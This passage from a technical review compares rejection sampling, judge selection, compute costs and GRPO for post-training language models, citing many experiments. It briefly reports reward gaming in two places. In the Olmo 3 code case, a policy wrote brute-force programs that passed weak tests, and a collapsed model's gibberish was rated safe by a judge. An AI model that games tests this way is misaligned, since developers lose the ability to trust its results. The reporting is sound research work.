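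These results support including the original, but perhaps for a different reason than the one that seems likely for Tülu 3. Because the documents were chosen for unsafe content, the judge may often have ranked the original last. DPO would then have used it as the rejected response, and the model would have benefited from a clear example of what to avoid. When the researchers trained only on the winner, which is closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, adding the original made almost no difference. However, that comparison had only one new continuation, along with an existing rewrite that was a safer version of the original.

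In the last row of the table, a weak model learned from its own writing without any selection and collapsed into meaningless sequences of words and symbols, which GPT-OSS-120B rated as very safe. A policy in post-training writes far better and would be much less likely to collapse, but the result shows why outside text matters more when the policy is weak.

Tan and colleagues also found that the judge mostly picked originals and rewrites at first, then chose the policy's own continuations more often as the policy improved. A developer who keeps the originals among the candidates in every round therefore doesn't have to decide in advance when the policy is good enough to replace them.

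In another test, the judge compared each continuation only with the original instead of with every other candidate. This took 16 comparisons rather than 136, but the win rate fell from 73.6% to 59.6% on ordinary openings and from 77.7% to 51.9% on unsafe ones. If two continuations both beat the original, these comparisons don't show which of them is better.

### Can the judge recognize a good original?

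Tan and colleagues had to train their judge because ordinary models did badly at the task. They tested several models on pairs containing an original continuation and a version that another model had deliberately damaged. Across seven kinds of text, Llama 3.1 8B picked the original 45% to 56% of the time, about chance, and Llama 3.3 70B picked it 66% to 85% of the time. The models tended to pick a continuation that felt complete over one that fitted its context better. Training raised the smaller model's validation score above 90%.

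Including the original would have helped little more with the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge than with a random judge. A judge that prefers complete-sounding text could do even worse than one that makes random errors, because an original cut off after 128 tokens will often stop mid-sentence. Originals in post-training datasets normally have proper endings, but a terse expert answer can still lose because of the biases described earlier toward length, formatting and responses from related models.

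Judges can also differ in how harshly they grade human-written text. With the same prompt, GPT-4o flagged definite factual errors in 2% of 200 original continuations, while GPT-OSS-120B flagged them in 21%. Some of the web text may have been wrong, but the two rates can't both be right. Filtering for accuracy with the harsher judge could discard many sound originals.

### Using the original as a guide

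The original can also serve as a reference for the judge, even if it never becomes a training example. In the same factuality tests, GPT-4o found definite errors in 43% of a model's continuations without seeing the original and in 63% when it could see it. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure hardly changed, from 53% to 55%. The researchers concluded from these tests and their own reading that judges work better when they can see the original.

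*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) introduces STaPLe, a method that uses original responses to decide which of a policy's responses need revision. STaPLe measures how many words the policy's first attempt shares with the original, in the same order. If the two are similar enough, it accepts the attempt. Otherwise, it shows the policy the original, and the policy names a principle that would improve its attempt, such as being more direct, and writes several revisions. STaPLe keeps the revision most similar to the original, or drops the prompt if no revision is more similar than the first attempt.

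The policy then trains on its own responses and the principles behind them, but not on the originals. Four rounds of this raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 26.9% to 33.4%. Training only on the best revisions, without the principles, gave 31.8%. Training on 50,000 originals gave 26.4%, slightly below the starting rate, and two other models showed the same pattern. The comparison isn't equal, because training on the originals lasted only one round and used fewer prompts.

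These results don't necessarily contradict the Tülu 3 finding, because the originals here were very different. They came from older preference datasets, summaries of Reddit posts and HotpotQA, where the reference answer is often only a few words long. The policies were modern chat models that could probably write better responses to many of the prompts. Such originals can still help a developer spot mistaken responses, even if they are poor examples of how to respond.

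Revising an existing response can also produce better candidates than starting again. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) alternates between revising an answer and judging the revision. It reports that GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to the best of ten written from scratch in 85% to 89% of comparisons on three datasets. This may partly reflect a preference for longer or more polished text.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) avoided that problem by using programs to check whether responses followed instructions. With ten instructions per prompt, Llama 3.3 70B followed 66% of them in its first draft. Choosing the best of five rewrites raised this to 70%, while choosing among five fresh responses helped less. A perfect judge would have reached 75% with the same rewrites. The rewrites started from the model's own draft, so a good original might help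 more. Neither experiment trained a model on the selected responses.

A developer could have the policy revise the original response and enter both versions as candidates. The revision would keep the original's knowledge but put it in the policy's own words, which would help if the original's wording is unfamiliar to the policy.

### Is the better response always the better training example?

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) argue in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* that a response's value as training data depends on its probability under the model as well as its quality. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. A token with probability 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 1% has a loss of 4.6. Training on an improbable response can therefore change the model a lot, including in ways unrelated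 to what makes the response good. They suggest that such large changes can damage knowledge from pretraining.

The GRAPE method collects responses to a prompt from several sources and keeps the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. The test used 350,400 prompts from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 training data that had at least two different responses. The pool contained the original responses and the chosen responses from the two projects' preference data. The table shows averages over six scores for chat, knowledge, reasoning, math and programming.

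| Responses used for fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 30.5 | 24.9 | 43.4 |
| One at random from the pool | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| The one the model finds most probable | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All responses in the pool | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

On this subset of the data, the originals alone did worse than a random choice from the pool for all three models, so Tülu 3's originals could be improved on. However, the alternatives had already won a comparison between responses, many of them from other strong models, and were not the policy's own attempts. The random choice also sometimes returned the original. The average hides some of the originals' strengths. For Llama, random choice raised the MATH score from 20.2 to 27.9 but lowered the LeetCode programming score from 17.2 to 13.3.

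Choosing the most probable response added another 2.5 to 3.8 points over random choice. Some of this gain may come from quality rather than familiarity, since a model may also assign low probability to mistakes. But there was a similar benefit on math, logic and programming problems after the answers were filtered for correctness. On those problems, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 with the most probable answers and 38.8 with answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5 7B, at 56.7 and 42.9, perhaps because the pool included answers from a larger Qwen model.

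A policy's own responses are the most familiar to it, but in the researchers' tests they were worse training data than the original responses. When they trained base models on answers from an already fine-tuned version of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4, compared with 36.8 for the dataset's originals. The other two models tested also got worse. On MATH, Mistral 7B scored 18.2% after training on solutions by Llama 3.1 70B, while a fresh copy trained on the fine-tuned Mistral's solutions scored 15.9%. The researchers blame a loss of variety, although the copied mistakes described earlier could have the same effect. No judge ranked these answers for quality, so good selection might have recovered some of the loss.

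The original response can be better written than the policy's best candidate, yet training on it can improve the policy less. A judge that considers only quality won't account for this. The effect is probably strongest when the original comes from a very different model, and weaker when the policy's best candidate is full of mistakes.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

In the Tülu 3 trial, the original responses may have helped because they were better than the new candidates, because they covered prompts the policy couldn't answer, or because they kept the dataset varied. A useful experiment would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts with three different sets of responses: the originals, the best new candidates, and the best responses chosen from both. Comparing the third model with the first would show whether selection improved the data.

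Another control would keep as many originals as the judge did, but on randomly chosen prompts. If the model trained on this mixture did as well as the one trained on the judge's choices, the benefit would come from including some outside data rather than from how the judge selected originals. Running the comparison separately on prompts the policy usually fails and prompts it usually answers well would show how much the originals help by supplying good answers where the policy rarely produces them.

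To separate the effects of quality and familiarity, the developer could have the policy paraphrase each original response without changing its content, and have people check that the paraphrases were equally good. If the paraphrases were more probable under the base model and training on them gave better results, familiarity would be the likely reason. If the results were the same as with the originals, the content would matter more than the wording.

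Before starting any of these training runs, a developer who has people label candidates to measure ρ could include the originals without identifying them. The same labels would then also give an estimate of δ. If ρ·m_n were well below δ, the developer would know not to replace the originals wholesale.

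## What does it cost, and can the cost be cut?

The Tülu 3 team thought the gains from rejection sampling were too small for the compute, so whether the method is worthwhile depends on how much compute it uses as much as on the gains. With a large judge, judging uses most of the compute. Several published methods mainly reduce the compute needed to generate candidates, so they help less when the judge is large.

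### A worked bill

Running a language model with P parameters takes about 2P arithmetic operations per token. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation to compare sources of training data. Training takes about 6P per token, because working out how to change each parameter takes roughly another 4P.

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy writes eight candidates of equal length and a 70-billion-parameter judge ranks them. The third column of the table gives the compute per token of response length. The last column gives the total for the 939,344 prompts in the final SFT mix of *Tülu 3*, assuming 500-token responses and a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

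| Step | Calculation | Billions of operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write eight candidates | 8 × 2 × 8 | 128 | 42 |
| Judge each one separately | 8 × 2 × 70 | 1,120 | 365 |
| Or run a knockout tournament | 7 × 2 responses × 2 × 70 | 1,960 | 639 |
| Or run a full round-robin | 28 × 2 responses × 2 × 70 | 7,840 | 2,557 |
| Train once on the winner | 6 × 8 | 48 | 16 |

Writing and ranking the candidates takes 26 times as much compute as the training pass that uses the winner if the judging is pointwise, and 166 times as much if it is a round-robin. Four rounds would take about 1,700 GPU-hours with pointwise judging or 10,500 with a round-robin, and the Tülu 3 procedure also reran the rest of post-training each time. A large developer could easily afford this for an 8-billion-parameter model. But compute grows in proportion to response length, so a reasoning model that writes 10,000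 tokens per answer would need 20 times as much.

The estimate leaves out several things that add compute. The judge has to read the prompt as well as the response, and a 2,000-token prompt would multiply the compute for pointwise judging by five unless the software processes the prompt once and reuses the result. If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each grade, pointwise judging doubles to 2,240 billion operations. Presenting each pair in both orders doubles the compute for a tournament or round-robin.

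Generation also takes longer per operation than reading. A judge can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, whereas the policy writes one token at a time and fetches its parameters from memory at each step. Unless the policy writes many responses in parallel, the processor spends much of its time waiting for those parameters, so 42 hours is a low estimate.

### Is it worth drawing more candidates?

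Doubling the number of candidates doubles the compute needed for generation and pointwise judging, but each doubling adds a smaller gain than the last. The table uses the normal model from earlier and gives gains in units of σ, the within-prompt spread in quality.

| Candidates | Extra cost (billions of operations) | Extra gain, perfect judge | ρ = 0.70 | ρ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 312 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
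| 4 to 8 | 624 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 8 to 16 | 1,248 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 16 to 32 | 2,496 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Going from 16 candidates to 32 takes eight times as much additional compute as going from two to four, but the gain is only about two-thirds as large. With the weak judge, the gain is only 0.08σ, which would be hard to detect in a trained model. A round-robin makes the larger step even less worthwhile, because doubling the candidates roughly quadruples the number of pairs to judge.

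A developer with spare prompts could use the same compute to cover more of them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on the error from training on a limited sample of prompts and responses. If every response takes the same compute, the bound is lowest with one response per prompt and as many prompts as possible. That can't apply directly to best-of-n, which needs at least two responses per prompt, but it agrees with the Tülu 3 team's finding that new prompts helped more than extra pairs from old ones. Long prompts are an exception, because once the policy has processed one, generating another response to it takes relatively little compute.

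### Stopping weak candidates early

A judge's score for a partial response can sometimes predict that the finished response will be poor. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 responses to one prompt with Llama 3 8B Instruct and scored each with a reward model after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were clearly correlated. Stopping every response that scored lower at 256 tokens than the response with the highest final score did at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still kept the best response.

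Nobody knows the winner's early score in advance, so Speculative Rejection drops responses when GPU memory runs low. It starts as many as several thousand responses at once, which fit in memory while they are short. When they grow enough to fill the memory, the reward model scores the unfinished responses and the method drops a fixed share of them, such as the lower-scoring half. It repeats this until the remaining responses are complete, then returns the highest-scoring one.

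With the base version of Llama 3 8B, Speculative Rejection on one GPU achieved a reward that ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. GPT-4 Turbo also judged answers from three models against the best of 120 ordinary ones. After a correction for length, Speculative Rejection won 70% of the time on average, versus 63% for the best of 3,840 ordinary answers. The advantage was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, at 59% versus 54%. Sun and colleagues note that this model writes shorter responses, which leaves fewer chances to cut them off early.

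These tests measured the savings when generating answers for users. A developer making training data should expect to save less, because eight or even 30 candidates for one prompt rarely fill a GPU's memory, and a developer with a million prompts can already fill it by working on many at once. The developer would still save tokens, but the value of that saving depends on what does the early scoring.

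In the worked example, suppose an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores all eight candidates halfway through writing and drops four, so the large judge scores only the four that finish. Writing then takes 96 billion operations per token, early scoring takes 64 billion, and final judging takes 560 billion. The total falls from 1,248 billion to 720 billion, mostly because the large judge reads fewer responses. If the large judge also did the early scoring, the total would be 1,216 billion, and almost all the saving would disappear.

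Dropping responses early risks losing one that starts poorly but would have been the best. Most reward models are trained on complete responses and may be less accurate on partial ones. Zhou and colleagues also had judges choose among partial solutions to math and programming problems as a model wrote them. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to score individual steps had a helpfulness of 0.195, compared with 0.138 for the best LLM judge, which was ten times its size.

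A response that stops mid-sentence makes a bad rejected example in a preference pair, because DPO could teach the policy little more than to finish its sentences. A developer who wants pairs can avoid this by letting one or two weak candidates run to the end.

### Catching errors with simple rules

Early checks take almost no compute if a simple program can do them. In *Know When To Fold 'Em*, Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026) had models invent math and science problems and then solve them. A program checked for arithmetic mistakes, signs of invented content and formatting errors after the problem, halfway through the solution and at the end. In one example, a model calculated 3 × 60 where the problem required 4 × 60, and the program stopped it after 254 tokens instead of the 875 the full solution would have taken.

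Across five models with at most 8 billion parameters, the paper reports that these checks used 11% to 77% fewer tokens. The range is actually wider, since its results include a saving of only about 1% for DeepSeek 7B on chemistry. It also compares all five models with a single baseline, so part of the difference may come from some models writing shorter solutions. The highest saving, 78.2%, comes from combining the checks with LYNX, a method that stops a model once it seems confident of its answer. LYNX alone used 25.1 million tokens and the combination used 23.7 million, so the checks contributed little to that saving.

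In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, the program wrongly stopped 3.2% of good solutions and missed 8.7% of bad ones on average. These error rates are tolerable for a check that needs no extra model, but Chowdhury and colleagues used problems where a program can recognize some mistakes. For the sleep question, similar rules might catch repetition or an answer in the wrong language, but not bad advice.

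### Drawing candidates in small batches

Another way to save computation is to stop drawing candidates once one is good enough. Rho and Lee drew 16 candidates, then another 16 only if their reward model scored none of the first 16 above zero, its threshold for an acceptable response. With a 270-million-parameter model writing film reviews, this took an average of 6.16 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.98 seconds when always drawing 32. The number of unacceptable responses that the reward model wrongly accepted rose slightly, from 210 to 225. The reduction in candidates was probably larger than the 23% reduction in time, because a GPU that writes responses in parallel takes more than half as long to write 16 as to write 32.

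How well this works depends on where the developer sets the bar. In the product-recommendation experiment by Zhu and colleagues, nearly every candidate passed, so the bar hardly helped. A higher bar can match the gain of ordinary best-of-n with fewer draws on average. Under the normal model with a perfect judge, the earlier rule of drawing until a response reaches the top quarter for its prompt gains 1.27σ with an average of four draws. Best-of-n needs six candidates to gain as much.

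To do this, a developer has to know which score marks the top quarter for each prompt separately, because scores aren't comparable between prompts. The developer also has to cap the number of draws, or a prompt with an unreachable threshold could use up the budget.

### Scoring with the policy's own hidden states

The judge accounts for 90% of the cost of writing and pointwise judging in the worked example, so replacing it with something much smaller would save the most. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's hidden states, which are lists of numbers that each layer already calculates as the model writes each token. In a preliminary test, a linear classifier used the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the model's math solutions were correct, with about 80% accuracy at each layer.

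Their scorer, SWIFT, joins the hidden states for each token t and calculates two weighted sums from them. One is a reward r_t, and the other, after a sigmoid function, becomes a weight g_t between 0 and 1 for how much that token should count. The score of the whole response is

R = Σ g_t·r_t / Σ g_t.

For Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT uses about 270,000 parameters, less than 0.005% of the number in an ordinary reward model. In the worked example, judging would take a few million operations per token instead of 1,120 billion. With the computation needed to write eight candidates and score them with a 70-billion-parameter judge, the developer could write 78 candidates and score them with SWIFT.

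Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 problems per dataset, with eight solutions to each, and compared it with reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers, averaged over three policies and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates. The last column gives results for a 7-billion-parameter reward model that they fine-tuned on the same kinds of problems.

| Dataset | SWIFT | Best ready-made reward model | Fine-tuned reward model |
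|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5% | 52.9% | 51.1% |
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Code comprehension | 71.7% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

The fine-tuned model is the fairer comparison, because SWIFT had also trained on each dataset. On GSM8K the two were almost equal, and elsewhere SWIFT led by three to eight points. SWIFT could probably use even less compute, since using only four of Llama 3.1 8B's layers lowered its average across three math datasets only from 74.6% to 74.5%.

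SWIFT's main limitation for making training data is that it has to learn from responses already marked right or wrong. If a developer has the correct answer to every prompt, a verifier can select the responses. SWIFT is more useful when only some prompts have known answers and the rest are similar to those. The experiments didn't include open-ended requests. SWIFT also needs retraining for each policy, probably after every round in a repeated loop, because training changes the policy's hidden states.

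### Spending more on some prompts

Drawing the same number of candidates for every prompt wastes some of them. If answers are either right or wrong and the policy is right with probability p, drawing one more answer after k raises the chance of having a correct one by

(1 − p)^k · p,

a formula that *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses to argue for smaller budgets on easy and probably unsolvable prompts. After four attempts, a fifth adds 8.2 points at p = 20%, but only 1.8 points at p = 2% and almost nothing at p = 95%.

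When quality varies continuously, it helps to give more candidates to prompts with a wider spread, but the benefit can be modest. For example, suppose two prompts share a budget of 16 candidates and one has five times the spread of the other. Under the normal model, giving 13 candidates to the prompt with the wider spread, instead of 8 to each, raises the total gain by only about 8%. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026), a study of neural networks that plan routes, also found that the gain depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs.

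The developer has to find out which prompts would benefit most from extra responses. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) draws a few responses to every prompt and uses their scores to allocate the rest of the budget. In the paper's two-prompt example with 50 responses in total, drawing ten for each prompt before allocating the other 30 gives an expected total reward of 1.87, compared with 1.72 for an equal division. Those figures are consistent with one prompt that the policy almost always gets right and another that it gets right 5% of the time. A developer who can draw only eight candidates per prompt has less room to explore, and an estimate of the spread from four scores is typically off by around 40%.

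*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani et al., 2024) instead trains a model to predict from the prompt alone how much extra responses would help. For chat, the researchers trained this predictor on eight responses to each of 50,000 prompts. Those 400,000 responses are about 5% of the number needed to generate eight candidates for every Tülu 3 prompt, so on a dataset that size the predictor would have to save more than 5% of responses to reduce the total generated. The same reward model scored the predictor's training data and evaluated the results, so the chat results can't show whether people would prefer the selected responses.

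Savings also vary by dataset. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) allowed up to eight samples per prompt. It saved more on MATH, where many prompts received fewer than eight, than on the easier GSM8K, where most prompts still received all eight.

The most direct test for training comes from *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, which repeatedly fine-tunes a policy on its own correct math solutions. It gives prompt i a number of samples proportional to

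G_i / √( p_i + α / p_i^(β−1) ),

where p_i is the share of correct solutions and G_i measures how strongly training on one would change the model. Without the α term, a prompt with a quarter of the success rate would get twice as many samples, all else equal. The α term brings the number back down for prompts the policy almost never solves.

This rule raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five math benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6%, but a 7-billion-parameter model stayed at 49.1%. The smaller model also reportedly learned two to four times as fast, measured in training updates. But the method first draws trial solutions to estimate p_i and G_i, and it draws as many per prompt as it later allocates on average. If it doesn't reuse them, each update requires twice as much generation, so a fourfold speedup in updates only halves total generation.

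### When is a cheaper judge a false economy?

A small judge costs less per candidate but may need many more candidates to achieve the same gain. The JETTS results for Skywork-Critic imply a recovery of about 19% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 31% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The table combines these figures with the normal model and the same 8-billion-parameter policy, assuming one reading per candidate.

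| Budget (billions of operations per token) | 8B judge: candidates | Gain | 70B judge: candidates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 9 | 0.28σ | 2 | 0.17σ |
| 1,248 | 39 | 0.41σ | 8 | 0.44σ |
| 4,992 | 156 | 0.51σ | 32 | 0.64σ |

The small judge is better at the smallest budget, where the large judge can compare only two candidates. The two are about equal at a budget of 1,248, and the large judge is better above that. Skywork-Critic actually compares responses in pairs, and comparing every pair would favor the large judge more because the large judge needs fewer candidates. Large pools also make over-optimization more likely, which the normal model does not include.

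The small judge compares much worse with the large one when the original responses are good. If the originals are 0.5σ better than the policy's average response, matching them takes 12 new candidates with the large judge, at a cost of 1,872, and around 140 with the small judge, at a cost of about 4,500. For math problems with short answers, majority voting avoids the cost of a judge.

### Paying for better responses instead

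A developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter judge could also use a model of that size to write the responses. One response would take 140 billion operations per token, about a ninth of the 1,248 billion needed to write and judge eight candidates from the small policy. It would also be a better training example than the selected candidate if its quality exceeded the policy's average by more than the gain from selection, which is 0.44σ in the middle row of the table. That is most likely on hard prompts, where all eight candidates may be wrong. Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, which needed no judge, followed similar logic.

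A developer whose policy is already the strongest model it can use doesn't have this option. A stronger model's unfamiliar style can also make its responses less useful for training, as the experiments with GRAPE suggested.

Bansal and colleagues found that sampling from a weaker model can be a better use of compute when answers are easy to check. They had Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters solve MATH problems. For the same compute, the smaller model could write three times as many solutions. After the researchers discarded solutions with wrong final answers, the smaller model's data covered 11% more problems and had 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem, but flawed reasoning behind a correct answer was also 7% more common.

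Even so, a separate 7-billion-parameter model was 6% more accurate, in relative terms, when it trained on the smaller model's solutions. The 27-billion-parameter model also improved more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. The result held with ten times as many samples from each source, and again when the researchers spent the same amount on solutions from Gemini 1.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro.

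The comparison holds only if checking the solutions takes no compute. Generating three solutions with the 9-billion-parameter model takes 54 billion operations per token, the same as generating one with the larger model. Having a 70-billion-parameter judge read all three would add 420 billion, bringing the total to almost nine times the compute for a single unjudged response from the larger model.

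## Does it pay when answers can be checked, and how does it compare with reinforcement learning?

For a math problem with a known answer, or a program with tests, a verifier can replace the judge. This takes very little compute and removes most of the judge's error. In the normal model, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 loses almost three-quarters of the possible gain, while a verifier that marks every answer correctly loses none. So if training on the verifier's choices still brings little improvement, the cause is something other than judge error.

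Real verifiers make some mistakes, often because they misread an answer's format. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) first used a verifier that expected the final answer on a line in one exact format. It marked 3,326 of 49,600 responses as wrong even though their answers were correct, in some cases only because the model had put the answer in bold. Almost a quarter of the problems that had seemed hard had correct answers that the verifier had rejected for their format. Chaudhry fixed the verifier before training anything.

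Tests for programs can also be too easy to pass. In the blog post *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, the Ai2 engineer who led Olmo 3's post-training for code describes using tests written by a language model. The tests had only short inputs, so the policy learned to write slow, brute-force programs that passed them but ran out of time on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems.

### How GRPO uses the same answers

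The main alternative for such tasks is reinforcement learning, usually with GRPO. Like rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it samples several answers to each problem and has a verifier mark them. Fine-tuning then keeps the correct answers and gives them equal weight. GRPO keeps all of them and gives answer i the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable.

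Suppose GRPO is given eight answers to each of two problems. If one answer to the harder problem is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven answers to the easier problem are correct, each of them gets 0.38. The correct answers therefore have the same total weight on both problems, whereas in rejection-sampling fine-tuning the easier problem would supply seven of the eight training examples. Problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong have no effect in GRPO, because every weight is zero.

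### One round of sampling against GRPO

Chaudhry compared the two methods on a synthetic counting task. In one of the harder problems, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and report the median, using the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. The answer is 652. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

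Chaudhry graded each problem's difficulty by sampling eight answers from the untrained policy. A problem was easy if at least six answers were correct and hard if at most one was. The easy training set had 100 easy problems, and the mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard ones. A curated set kept the 73 problems from the mixed set whose eight answers included both correct and wrong ones, since GRPO can learn only from such groups of answers.

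On the easy and mixed sets, each method used 19,200 sampled answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew them all from the base model at the start, 192 per problem. GRPO drew 64 at each of 300 steps, using the latest policy. Chaudhry ran 27 trials to choose the fine-tuning settings, nine for each training set, but used one existing recipe for GRPO. The 100 validation problems were too few to distinguish settings a few points apart, but the trials make it unlikely that poor tuning explains a large gap.

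Before training, Chaudhry registered three comparisons: mixed against easy problems for each method, curated against mixed problems for fine-tuning, and GRPO against fine-tuning on the curated problems. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the standard deviation across three training seeds and went in the same direction on a separate set of harder problems. Chaudhry predicted that fine-tuning on the curated problems would remove most of GRPO's advantage.

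The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems. Greedy accuracy comes from one answer in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Sampled accuracy is the average over eight answers at a temperature of 1.0.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning, easy problems | 65.9% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuning, mixed problems | 69.6% | 54.4% |
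| Fine-tuning, curated problems | 66.9% | 51.2% |
| Three rounds of fine-tuning, curated problems | 70.1% | 58.5% |
| GRPO, easy problems | 74.3% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, mixed problems | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| GRPO, curated problems | 77.8% | 76.3% |
| GRPO, mixed problems, reward for format only | 63.7% | 60.3% |
| GRPO, mixed problems, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% |

A single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning barely changed greedy accuracy. In the registered comparison, on the curated set, GRPO led by 10.9 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.1), but it had 19,200 samples and fine-tuning had 14,016. GRPO also led by 8.4 points on the easy set and 9.2 on the mixed set. These two comparisons are fairer in that both methods had the same number of samples, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results.

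Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems. The base model solved 29% of them, the fine-tuned models solved 23% to 30%, and the GRPO model trained on the mixed set solved 58%.

Fine-tuning raised sampled accuracy by 9 to 12 points, but much of that gain may reflect better formatting rather than better reasoning. When GRPO rewarded any response that gave an explicit final answer, right or wrong, sampled accuracy rose by 18 points. On GSM8K, GRPO with this format reward matched ordinary GRPO at about 93%, compared with 88% for the base model and 91% to 92% for the fine-tuned models. The gain in greedy accuracy on the counting task is harder to attribute to formatting, because the format reward lowered greedy accuracy on that task.

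GRPO's models also wrote longer answers and more often hit the limit of 4,352 tokens, which counted as a failure. Even if every cut-off answer from the fine-tuned models had been correct and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least six points. Doubling the limit at test time increased GRPO's lead on the curated set to 15 points. On the separate set of harder problems, between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers hit the original limit, so those results are weak evidence of which method generalizes better.

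### Why did the correct answers teach so little?

The policy could already find most of the answers it needed. In 192 attempts, it correctly answered 95 of the 100 mixed problems at least once. The base model solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the GRPO models did. GRPO helped by making the policy give these answers reliably.

One reason fine-tuning failed to do this is that its data came mostly from easy problems, which the policy could already solve. In 192 attempts per problem, the policy produces about 173 correct answers to a problem it solves 90% of the time, but only about ten to one it solves 5% of the time. Hard problems made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept for training.

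As training went on, GRPO shifted in the other direction, toward problems that the policy still sometimes got wrong. At first, 26% to 29% of its groups on the mixed set had identical rewards and so contributed no training signal. By the end, 61% to 70% did. Chaudhry suggests making fine-tuning less lopsided by limiting the number of correct answers kept per problem, but didn't test this. The allocation rule in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* addresses the same imbalance by drawing more samples for problems with low success rates.

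Fine-tuning also never penalizes failures, as in the sleep example, whereas GRPO can directly make a common mistake less likely. Another problem is that the samples still come from the base model after training has changed the policy, which now makes different mistakes and can solve problems it rarely solved before. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, distinguishes ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning from an online version that samples from the current policy. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), online sampling helps most late in training, when the policy has moved far from its starting point.

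Chaudhry tested part of this explanation by splitting the sampling on the curated problems into three rounds of 64 answers per problem. The second and third rounds sampled from the newly trained policy. Greedy accuracy was 3.2 points higher than with one round, which closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. But the three-round version also trained on more answers and took more training steps. Running the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the 30% is a rough estimate.

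That variation also makes the smaller effects uncertain. Curating the problems lowered fine-tuning's accuracy by 2.7 points, contrary to the prediction, and using mixed rather than easy problems raised it by 3.7 points. GRPO's lead is too large for that variation to explain, but it comes from one synthetic task, one 4-billion-parameter model and three seeds. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of learning from failures, weighting problems differently and refreshing samples 300 times.

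### Refreshing the samples throughout training

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, got much better results from a version of rejection sampling called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). In each iteration, the latest policy writes four answers to each of 1,024 math problems from a collection of about 860,000. A verifier selects the correct answers, and the policy trains on them.

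They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for the policy changing while it trains on a batch. It weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it, and uses clipping to limit the effect of extreme ratios. The correction worked only with clipping, and results without clipping were worse than with ordinary RAFT.

The table shows average accuracy on three math benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem. Reinforce is a simple reinforcement learning method. Here, it gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer −1.

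| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

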